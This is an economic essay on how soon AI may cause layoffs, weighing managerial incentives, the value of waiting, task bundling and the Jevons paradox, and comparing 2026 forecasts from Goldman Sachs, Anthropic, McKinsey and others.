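Suppose the shareholders of Carla's insurer expect a profit of $10 million a year, and the company makes $12 million. If AI could replace ten billing clerks and save $600,000, the managers can pass up the saving without shareholders complaining. But if a bad year reduces profit to $9.5 million, saving that $600,000 would bring profit back above $10 million, and the clerks lose their jobs.

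Williamson described companies that, when they got into trouble, cut a large share of their salaried staff and went on producing much as before. In his theory, managers protect unnecessary jobs only while profits are comfortable, so the theory supports a delay in layoffs better than it supports Hanania's conclusion.

A preference for having staff also doesn't explain very well why AI in particular hasn't led to layoffs. Managers in 1985 presumably enjoyed being in charge of people as much as managers do now, yet many typists lost their jobs. A constant preference can explain why companies always employ more people than they need, but it is much less able to explain why they wouldn't cut jobs as the preference gets more expensive. Keeping ten unnecessary clerks costs the insurer $600,000 a year, but keeping 80 would cost $4.8 million, which is hard to hide from shareholders.

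The best tests of managers' preferences come from laws that many US states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, someone buys a company against its managers' wishes, often planning to replace managers who waste money. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared factories whose parent companies gained this protection with those whose parent companies didn't. A company comes under the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, so two factories in the same town can come under different laws. Protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell.

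Managers who wanted bigger empires would have opened more factories. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that managers may instead prefer a quiet life without difficult decisions. Their suggestion fits Hanania's last reason, guilt about cutting jobs, much better than his first.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied the same laws in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, published in 2010. They found that profits fell and wages and overhead costs rose in industries with little competition, but that protection from takeovers made no significant difference where companies had many rivals. The manager Hanania describes is therefore most believable at a company with few competitors, and perhaps in a government office, though neither study covered government.

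Investors can also demand cuts without buying the whole company. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that an activist investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and they use the example to argue that AI wasn't the real cause. The layoffs are also an example of investors getting cuts that a manager who liked having staff would have avoided.

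Competitors with lower costs can have the same effect. MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026) describes a book by Paul Cheek, who argues that companies lose ground when they keep people involved in decisions that AI could make more efficiently. New companies may have the biggest advantage, because they have no existing staff to lay off. An insurer founded in 2027 could start with 30 billing clerks, while an older one has 110. But the new insurer might need many years to win enough customers to worry Carla's employer, so this kind of pressure is slow.

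Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, expects change sooner. In May he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that cutting staff while growing fast, as his company had done, was "likely going to become the norm over the next year." Farrell (2026) quotes the article in *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince* and calls it self-congratulatory. By late November, halfway through that year, official figures still showed no wave of layoffs.

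Some managers gain from layoffs. In *Layoffs and AI* (2026), the blogger baazaa argues that ambitious managers get promoted fastest during reorganizations, so they lobby for as many as possible. Like Hanania's list, this is one person's view of office life. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* draws on interviews with 50 middle managers, who felt they had to make AI projects look more successful than they were. Executives who believe these exaggerated accounts may cut people the company still needs.

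Norms against layoffs also tend to weaken in a slump. For *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession*, the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 people, many of them employers, during the downturn of the early 1990s. Employers generally preferred layoffs to pay cuts, largely because a pay cut hurts the morale of everyone who stays. A manager who would feel guilty about replacing Carla in a good year may feel he has no choice in a bad one, especially if other insurers are cutting jobs too.

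### When replacing a worker doesn't pay

A company whose managers care only about profit might still keep Carla because replacing her would be a bad investment. Walter Oi explained why in *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor* (1962). An employer spends money to find and train each worker, and loses that money if the worker leaves. So it can make sense to keep a trained worker through a few slow months, even if her work is worth less than her pay during that time. Hiring and training usually cost more for skilled workers, so employers have more reason to keep them.

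For *Labor and Output over the Business Cycle*, published in 1985, Jon Fay and James Medoff asked managers of US factories about labor hoarding, which means keeping workers a business doesn't currently need. At the bottom of a slump, the typical factory paid for about 8% more hours of blue-collar work than production required. Roughly half of the extra hours went into other useful work, such as maintenance, and the rest were hoarded.

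Unlike a hoarded machinist in the 1980s, who had too little to do, Carla is busy all day with disputes that AI could settle. So the signs that most employees were busy in 2026 don't show how many of them AI could replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor list several drawbacks of firing people to make room for AI, including severance, lower morale and the risk of having to rehire. A company also loses what experienced workers know about how it operates, which they need to use AI well. But most of these losses occur once, while the company saves the worker's pay every year. If severance and installation cost $25,000 and AI saves $40,000 a year, the company recovers the money in less than eight months, so one-time costs alone can't delay layoffs for very long.

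Uncertainty can delay layoffs for longer. Suppose Carla costs the insurer $60,000 a year, and an AI system that might be able to do her job costs $20,000. The insurer thinks there is a 60% chance that the system can handle her disputes. If it can't, the insurer saves nothing and loses $70,000 on mishandled disputes and recruiting and training a new clerk. In a year, other insurers' experience will show whether the system works. The table compares the insurer's gains over three years.

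| | Replace Carla now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| If the system works (60% chance) | Gains $95,000 | Gains $55,000 |
| If the system fails (40% chance) | Loses $95,000 | Keeps Carla and loses nothing |
| Average | Gains $19,000 | Gains $33,000 |

Replacing Carla now would make money on average. Waiting makes $14,000 more, because avoiding an expensive mistake is worth more than the year's savings the insurer gives up. Fast progress in AI can strengthen the case for waiting, since next year's system may be easier to install. If the one-time costs fell from $25,000 to $10,000 during the year, the average gain from waiting would rise to $42,000.

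With the numbers in the table, the insurer should stop waiting and replace Carla once it thinks the chance of success is above about 70%. If this argument is right, layoffs will be delayed. They could even come in a wave without a recession, because thousands of employers are watching the same few AI models and might all gain confidence in them at about the same time. But AI will probably become reliable enough for different jobs in different years, which would spread the layoffs out.

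Uncertainty also discourages hiring. If Carla quits, the insurer might have to spend $20,000 to recruit and train a replacement, even though AI could take over the job a year later. It may prefer to pay the other clerks overtime until it knows whether AI can do the work. An employer who is unsure about AI therefore has a reason to avoid both firing and hiring. Many employers acting this way would produce a low-hire, low-fire market, though uncertainty about tariffs could do the same.

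Many executives told Davenport and Srinivasan that they had already cut jobs in anticipation of AI. The survey's 60% figure for such cuts includes small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fairer comparison, which is that 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and 2% had made them because of AI already in use. They also quote J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who says that when he asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a tested system ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they don't.

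These executives may be careless, or they may have a reason to hurry that the table leaves out. If a company's share price jumps when it announces AI layoffs, as Block's did, waiting a year also means going without that gain for a year. The value of waiting probably predicts layoffs better at employers that investors and reporters aren't watching, which is where most layoffs happen.

### Work that AI leaves for people

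Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI can't do the whole job. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI as a "normal technology", a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into useful products, and other businesses need more time to adopt them. They also predict that people will spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

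In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied this to software engineering, where AI is most advanced and few regulations slow it down. They compare the work to a sandwich with three layers, in which engineers decide what to build, build it, and deliver it to users. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't be enough to automate the other two. For Carla, the middle would be looking up codes and drafting letters. She would still choose which disputes were worth fighting and get the hospital to accept the result.

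Fortune (2026) describes a team that works this way on an investing product called AlphaSpace. Its members talk until they agree on what they want, then set AI agents to work. They released more than 100 new features in about two months. The team is a good example of people spending more of their time on decisions, but a new product always has many features left to build. A team maintaining an old product might use the same agents and need fewer people.

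Narayanan and Kapoor also looked into news stories about AI layoffs at software companies and found another explanation every time. When Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, cut about 3,000 jobs in May, its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". By late May, only one company, Nespresso, had ticked the box for automation on a New York State layoff notice. It laid off 46 people, out of about 25,000 laid off in the state in that period.

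This is strong evidence that AI had caused few layoffs by the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence for the prediction in the essay's title (the word "won't"), because AI agents got much better at finishing whole projects in the following months.

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu treat each job as a bundle of tasks. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, they argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. If separating them is cheap, AI takes over those tasks and the person's role narrows, as Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* explains. If it is expensive, employers have a reason to leave the whole job with a person.

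Carla's job may be harder to split than it looks. Writing to hospitals helps her learn which ones will compromise, so she may get worse at negotiating if AI writes the letters. Her manager can see whether a dispute ended well but may not be able to tell which step went wrong. A Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance summary of a talk by Garicano gives both kinds of reason for keeping tasks together. It also describes jobs made up of well-defined tasks that are easy to check, where AI can quickly lower the price of the work. Demand, regulation or a preference for dealing with people might still protect those jobs.

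Radiologists are the usual example of workers whom employers have kept even though AI can do part of their job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, judge how urgent each case is and sign the report.

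But an aging population also needs more scans, and a hospital can't let software take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Few office workers have that kind of protection, so the example is poor evidence about whether billing clerks, for instance, will keep their jobs. It is still good evidence that AI can do an important task without eliminating the job.

If AI leaves this much work for people, there may be no wave of layoffs, even in a recession. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan argued that nothing AI companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, so he isn't predicting that everyone will keep their current job. A Carnegie Endowment map of the debate puts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", along with Daron Acemoglu.

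Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view doesn't rule out a larger effect in 2028. In a 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess".

### The last 10% and the Jevons paradox

Dario Amodei suggests that people will all move to the 10% of a job that AI leaves, but this works only if there is far more of that 10% to do. He expects there will be because of the Jevons paradox, in which customers want more work done as it gets cheaper. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power led people to use many more engines.

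Lower prices can save everyone's job only if demand grows a lot. Suppose 100 programmers make 100 programs a year, and AI starts doing 90% of the work on each. Ten programmers can now make all 100, so the other 90 keep their jobs only if customers buy 1,000 programs a year. If programmers' pay was 60% of the price, and AI costs almost nothing, the price can fall by about 54%. Customers would have to buy ten times as many programs in response to a price cut of just over half, which is possible for a few products but unlikely for most.

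Sales don't have to grow as much to keep all the programmers employed if the remaining work grows too, as Narayanan expects. Suppose programmers spend three times as long as before on planning and checking each program. Each program then takes 30% of the original work instead of 10%, so customers need to buy only about 3.3 times as many programs. But the price falls by 42% instead of 54%, so customers have less reason to buy more.

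Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI* that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy and not on the technology. The same software could add jobs in one industry and eliminate them in another, depending on how much more customers buy. People won't get sick more often because insurers can settle bills cheaply, so billing looks like a bad candidate for the Jevons paradox. (It might become a better one if hospitals used AI to dispute ten times as many bills.)

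History suggests that demand can protect jobs for a long time but not forever. James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) found that employment in the US textile, steel and car industries grew for decades, even as machines reduced the work needed for each yard of cloth or ton of steel. Employment began to fall once further price cuts no longer led customers to buy much more. In these industries, the Jevons paradox delayed job losses for much longer than Goldman expects AI layoffs to be delayed.

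Elsie Peng estimated for Goldman that AI adds a little over a third as many jobs as it eliminates. That is roughly the most that new demand could be offsetting now, since it may not explain all of the added jobs. The balance could improve, because businesses can cut a post faster than customers find new uses for cheaper work.

### Critics of the "normal technology" view

The sandwich comparison works only as long as people are better than AI at deciding and delivering. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the debate depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything people can. If it will, there are no jobs left to move to. The blogger sees no reason why managing other AI systems should be an exception, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing any kind of work and train the next model on the recordings.

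*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer play as a team, and for years he argued that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the essay, the human stopped being useful around 2013, and computers have pulled further ahead since. Someone who checks an AI's work could become unnecessary in the same way.

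Chess is a simpler case than office work because its rules never change and everyone agrees on who won. AI also isn't yet a dependable judge of its own output. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI evaluator on freelance projects, the evaluator passed three times as many as human judges did. But this result only describes 2026 models, and the critics are right that it doesn't show people will always be needed. If an AI could do all of Carla's job, the cost of splitting it would also be irrelevant.

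The LessWrong essay also objects that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted." This is a fair point about what AI may eventually do, but institutions decide whom to employ, so they matter a great deal for predicting layoffs in 2028. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

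Narayanan concedes in return that his framework would not hold if something broke the pattern of the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the next few years than their titles suggest, as long as AI progress doesn't speed up sharply. If it does, past technologies become a poor guide for Narayanan and also for Goldman, whose estimate of displacement relies on them too.

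### Smaller staffs without layoffs

Employers can end up with far fewer workers without firing anyone. Naked Capitalism's *Big Employers Using AI to Decimate White Collar Jobs* (2025) quotes a press report that the bank Wells Fargo had reduced its headcount in each of the previous 20 quarters, by 23% in total. Its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said the bank was using attrition "as our friend". AI can't explain the whole decline, because it began about two years before ChatGPT came out.

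A company can shrink this much quite easily. If 15% of its staff leave each year and it replaces two out of every three, it will be 23% smaller after five years. It pays no severance, and no manager has to feel like a bad guy. A manager who can't bring himself to fire Carla may find it easy to leave her job unfilled after she leaves, which makes Hanania's argument a much weaker reason to expect AI to spare jobs.

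Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI to affect employment mainly through slower hiring, which is what the payroll studies have found so far. Layoffs could therefore stay low even if Goldman is right about how many jobs AI can replace. Spread over ten years, Goldman's 9% is about 0.9% of workers a year. A company where 15% of the staff leave each year could cut that many jobs by not replacing 6 out of every 100 people who leave.

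But the cuts won't fall evenly. If AI becomes able to do the work of 60 of the insurer's 110 billing clerks in a single year, and 16 of them leave on their own, the insurer has to lay off 44 people or keep paying them for work that AI could do. Fewer people also quit when jobs are hard to find. Departures were lower than usual in 2026, so an employer who wanted to shrink quickly would have had to lay off more people.

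## How other forecasts compare

Published forecasts of AI's effect on jobs range from almost nothing to 20% unemployment, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they measure different things over different periods. Goldman's economists estimate how many people will lose their current jobs, McKinsey's consultants estimate how many will have to change occupation, and Dario Amodei forecast the unemployment rate. Several of the forecasts are close to Goldman's once these differences are taken into account.

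### How high unemployment could go

Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years is the best-known high forecast. His later statements about jobs have been milder. At Davos in January 2026, he said that economic growth of 5% to 10% a year could come with 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. That is the bottom of his earlier range. By May he was talking about the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase demand for it.

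Economists at his own company have since worked out what would produce such numbers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled the US economy up to 2030. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can do by how often people use it for them, which gives the share of work that AI affects. They then make assumptions about how much of that work AI does alone, how many new tasks appear for people, and how quickly displaced office workers find other jobs. The net loss of tasks in the table is a rough calculation from the rows above it.

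| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Net loss of tasks for people | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

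Only the extreme scenario reaches even the lower part of Amodei's range. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some outside economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data.

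The substantial scenario is close to Goldman's forecast. It adds 0.8 percentage points to unemployment, compared with the 0.6 that Goldman estimated in March. The net fall in office jobs between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 equals about 2.5% of workers. Goldman's 9%, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 3% in the same period, but it counts everyone who loses a job.

Korinek and colleagues left out recessions, when Goldman expects most of the layoffs. They also left out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing layoffs elsewhere. Both omissions probably make their unemployment figures too low. More broadly, the economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that most economic studies of AI focus on how much more it will let us produce, and few ask what people will want the extra output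 for.

### Forecasts of slower change

Most economists expect much less disruption than in the extreme scenario, even if AI becomes extremely capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

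When the researchers asked the economists to suppose that this happened, the median economist forecast long-run growth of 3.5% a year and unemployment of 6%. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% and unemployment nearly 12%, even though the scenario leaves out better robots. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than whether it will arrive.

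The economists expected many people to leave the labor force and so not be counted as unemployed. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. That drop amounts to nearly 10 million people, though some would have retired anyway.

The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the rise in AI's scores on freelance projects, so the 14% may be out of date. The institute asked similar groups again in the spring. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reported that about 80% of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look a lot like 2026. The spring survey was also done months before the strongest current models came out.

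McKinsey's forecast looks smaller than Goldman's mainly because it counts fewer kinds of job loss. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation by 2035, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Goldman's figure is 15 million. If another insurer hired Carla to settle billing disputes, Goldman would still count her as displaced, but McKinsey would count her only if she had to move to a different kind of work.

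Ramírez and colleagues expect automation to remove work equivalent to 36 million jobs, and economic growth to create demand for more than 40 million. But only about one in seven of the workers who have to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining. Almost half would face large skill gaps, earn less or need a credential they don't have.

Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, guessed in September that unemployment in ten years won't be very different from 4.1%, Goldman Sachs reported. This is compatible with the bank's displacement estimate, because displaced workers can find new jobs within the decade. His guess could also be right if unemployment reached 8% in 2030 and returned to 4% by 2036.

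Daron Acemoglu, usually considered a skeptic, expects some effects earlier than Goldman does. On the June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, he predicted slightly more layoffs or slower hiring in jobs exposed to AI in 2027. He also expects a net loss of less than 2% to 4% of jobs within five years.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI is improving explosively but doubt that the economy will grow explosively too. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. At 4.7% a year, the economy would double in about 15 years.

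They list five conditions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits. One is that people keep spending heavily on what AI produces. If AI makes insurance billing almost free, people may spend the savings on restaurants and nursing care, which still need workers. Growth then slows to the pace of those industries, but the extra spending there gives Carla somewhere to look for a job.

Someone can therefore doubt explosive growth without doubting layoffs. Growth of 4.5% would be about 2.5 points above the recent trend. If the increase came entirely from productivity, Briggs's historical ratio would imply that AI displaces 1.5% of workers a year, compared with 0.9% in Goldman's forecast. Moll and Imas don't make this calculation, but their baseline probably implies more disruption than Goldman expects.

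### Other banks and the Federal Reserve

Other banks broadly agree with Goldman about 2027. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley forecast US growth of 1.9% to 2.5%, according to a Bloomberg story that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published on December 2. The story also reports that economists don't expect widespread job losses from AI before 2028, but the only economist it names on this point is Goldman's David Mericle.

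The banks' main worry for 2027 is that the AI boom could end. Michael Feroli's team at JPMorgan warned that an economy relying on one main source of growth is vulnerable if that source weakens, but expected only a limited slowdown in AI spending. If AI shares fell sharply, companies might cut investment and wealthy households might spend less, which could cause a recession.

Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh raised the same danger on November 16, saying that falling returns on AI investment could cause "an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). He also acknowledged that adopting AI could lead to widespread job loss, and said the Fed's staff had begun to evaluate different scenarios (Rugaber, 2026). Four days earlier, Fed Governor Barr had referred to scenarios he presented in a speech earlier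 in the year (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*).

Unemployment could rise either because AI replaces workers or because it disappoints investors. The two causes might look much the same at first in a national jobs report.

### The forecasts side by side

Few of these forecasters have given a probability.

| Who | What they forecast | By when | Stated chance | Based on |
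|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman (Briggs) | Up to 9% of workers displaced | About ten years | None | Past technologies |
| Amodei | Unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2030 at the latest | None | Judgment |
| Korinek and colleagues | Unemployment of 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% | Start of 2030 | None, deliberately | Model of tasks and job search |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 59.1% of adults in the labor force if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | 14% for rapid progress | Survey |
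| Ramírez and colleagues | 6 to 16 million workers changing occupation | 2035 | None | Model of demand for workers |
| Acemoglu | Net job losses of less than 2% to 4% | 2031 | None | Judgment |
| Hatzius | Unemployment near 4.1% | 2036 | "Best guess" | Judgment |
| Moll and Imas | Growth below 10% a year | 2036 to 2041 | Above 10% "extremely unlikely" | Growth theory |
| JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley | Growth of 1.9% to 2.5% | 2027 | None | Annual outlooks |

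### Goldman's record on timing

Goldman was right that 2026 would pass without a wave of AI layoffs. When its economists published their outlook for that year in late 2025, they thought the largest productivity gains from AI were still a few years away, according to Fox Business' *US economy expected to grow faster in 2026 despite stagnant job market*. They say roughly the same now, so the November 2026 outlook didn't obviously push the date back.

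Goldman's economists also did well on growth. They forecast 2.6% for 2026 when the consensus was 2%, and forecasters now expect about 2.6%.

Their unemployment forecast was less accurate. They expected the rate to settle at around 4.5%, with no "meaningful decline anytime soon". It fell from 4.6% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, though partly because the labor force shrank. They could also "easily imagine" unemployment rising if useful AI applications arrived early or managers focused more on cutting labor costs.

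Both of those things happened to some extent. AI agents improved greatly, and in May companies announced more AI-related job cuts than in any month before. Unemployment fell anyway. The slow spread of AI is the simpler explanation, though the economists may have overestimated how much either change would matter. The share of businesses using AI rose only from 17% to 25% in about a year, so most employers had no new AI application to cut jobs with.

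Goldman's warnings in early 2026 were too gloomy as well. Mericle feared a hiring freeze, but employers have since added about 70,000 jobs a month, many more than the 11,000 he estimated as the underlying rate in January. Briggs's March warning of early job losses was partly right because announced AI layoffs jumped that spring, but there were too few to affect the national figures.

This record deserves only modest weight, because a forecast that layoffs will stay low for another year is right in most years. Goldman's economists haven't yet had to predict when layoffs will rise, which is much harder.

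### What divides the forecasters

Forecasters can use the same method and still get very different answers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives the example of two influential 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers used the same formula for AI's effect on productivity, but with different assumed inputs.

Of these assumptions, adoption matters as much as the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's model, if AI could do half of all tasks but people used it for only a fifth of those, it would affect 10% of work. That is less than in the substantial scenario, where AI can do only 30% of tasks but people use it more. The company also surveyed almost 11,000 American adults. The median respondent expected more capable AI than in the substantial scenario, but the answers implied the same unemployment rate, 4.6%.

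Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI will get "really, really good" but will make its way into the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Acemoglu thinks most large employers need reliable, ready-made applications, a kind of Microsoft Office for AI, before they can use it widely. If a few software companies start selling such applications, adoption could speed up suddenly, because employers would no longer have to build their own.

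MIT researcher Neil Thompson expects gradual change. He compares AI to a rising tide that workers can see coming, rather than a wave that washes people away without warning. His research suggests that the tide is more common, although he adds that a tide can also rise fast.

The forecasters also disagree about whether new work will appear in time. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for people appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. Briggs relies on the long record of new jobs, while Acemoglu puts more weight on the decades since 1980. The extreme scenario has no new tasks at all. Nothing like that happened in those 70 years, but no earlier technology could also learn the new tasks.

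More argument may not bring the sides closer. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. After the two groups read each other's arguments, with rewards for understanding them, the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the experts' stayed at 25%. In a later study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's case, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The article attributes this to arguments that are too weak to outweigh people's initial beliefs.

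### What 2027 could prove wrong

Goldman's forecast for 2027 is among the easiest to test. If the layoff rate rose from 1% to 1.3% and stayed there, the prediction of another low-fire year would be wrong. If a recession caused the rise, Briggs could still be right about how automation layoffs happen, even though the outlook was wrong about 2027. The other banks' growth forecasts are just as easy to check, but they provide little information about AI and jobs.

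Acemoglu's prediction for 2027 is harder to judge because he expects only slightly more layoffs or slower hiring, and only in some jobs, which national totals wouldn't show. Payroll studies like the one from Stanford might show it if the gap between AI-exposed and other occupations kept widening or spread to older workers.

Amodei's forecast period extends beyond the end of 2027. If unemployment were 4% then, it would have to rise by six points in the remaining 29 months to reach 10%. Such a rise is possible, since unemployment rose by five points in 22 months during the financial crisis, but it would take a shock of about the same size.

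If there are few AI layoffs in 2027, we still won't know which of Anthropic's scenarios we are in, because almost all of the difference between them comes after that year. Korinek and colleagues say the weak effects so far fit both a modest change and the start of an extreme one. Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that we will learn over the next year or two how fast AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. Those signs would appear before layoffs. A jump in the share of businesses where AI has taken over many tasks, now about one in 700, would make the higher scenarios more likely even if unemployment hadn't changed.

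McKinsey's forecast for 2035 and Hatzius's guess for 2036 can't be settled by the end of 2027. A single year of growth above 10% would be strong evidence against Moll and Imas, but slow growth in 2027 would be only weak evidence for them, because they are looking at least ten years ahead. Moll has bet $40,000 that US output per person won't grow by 15% in a single year before the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He could lose as soon as there is one such year, but he can't win until the end of 2033.
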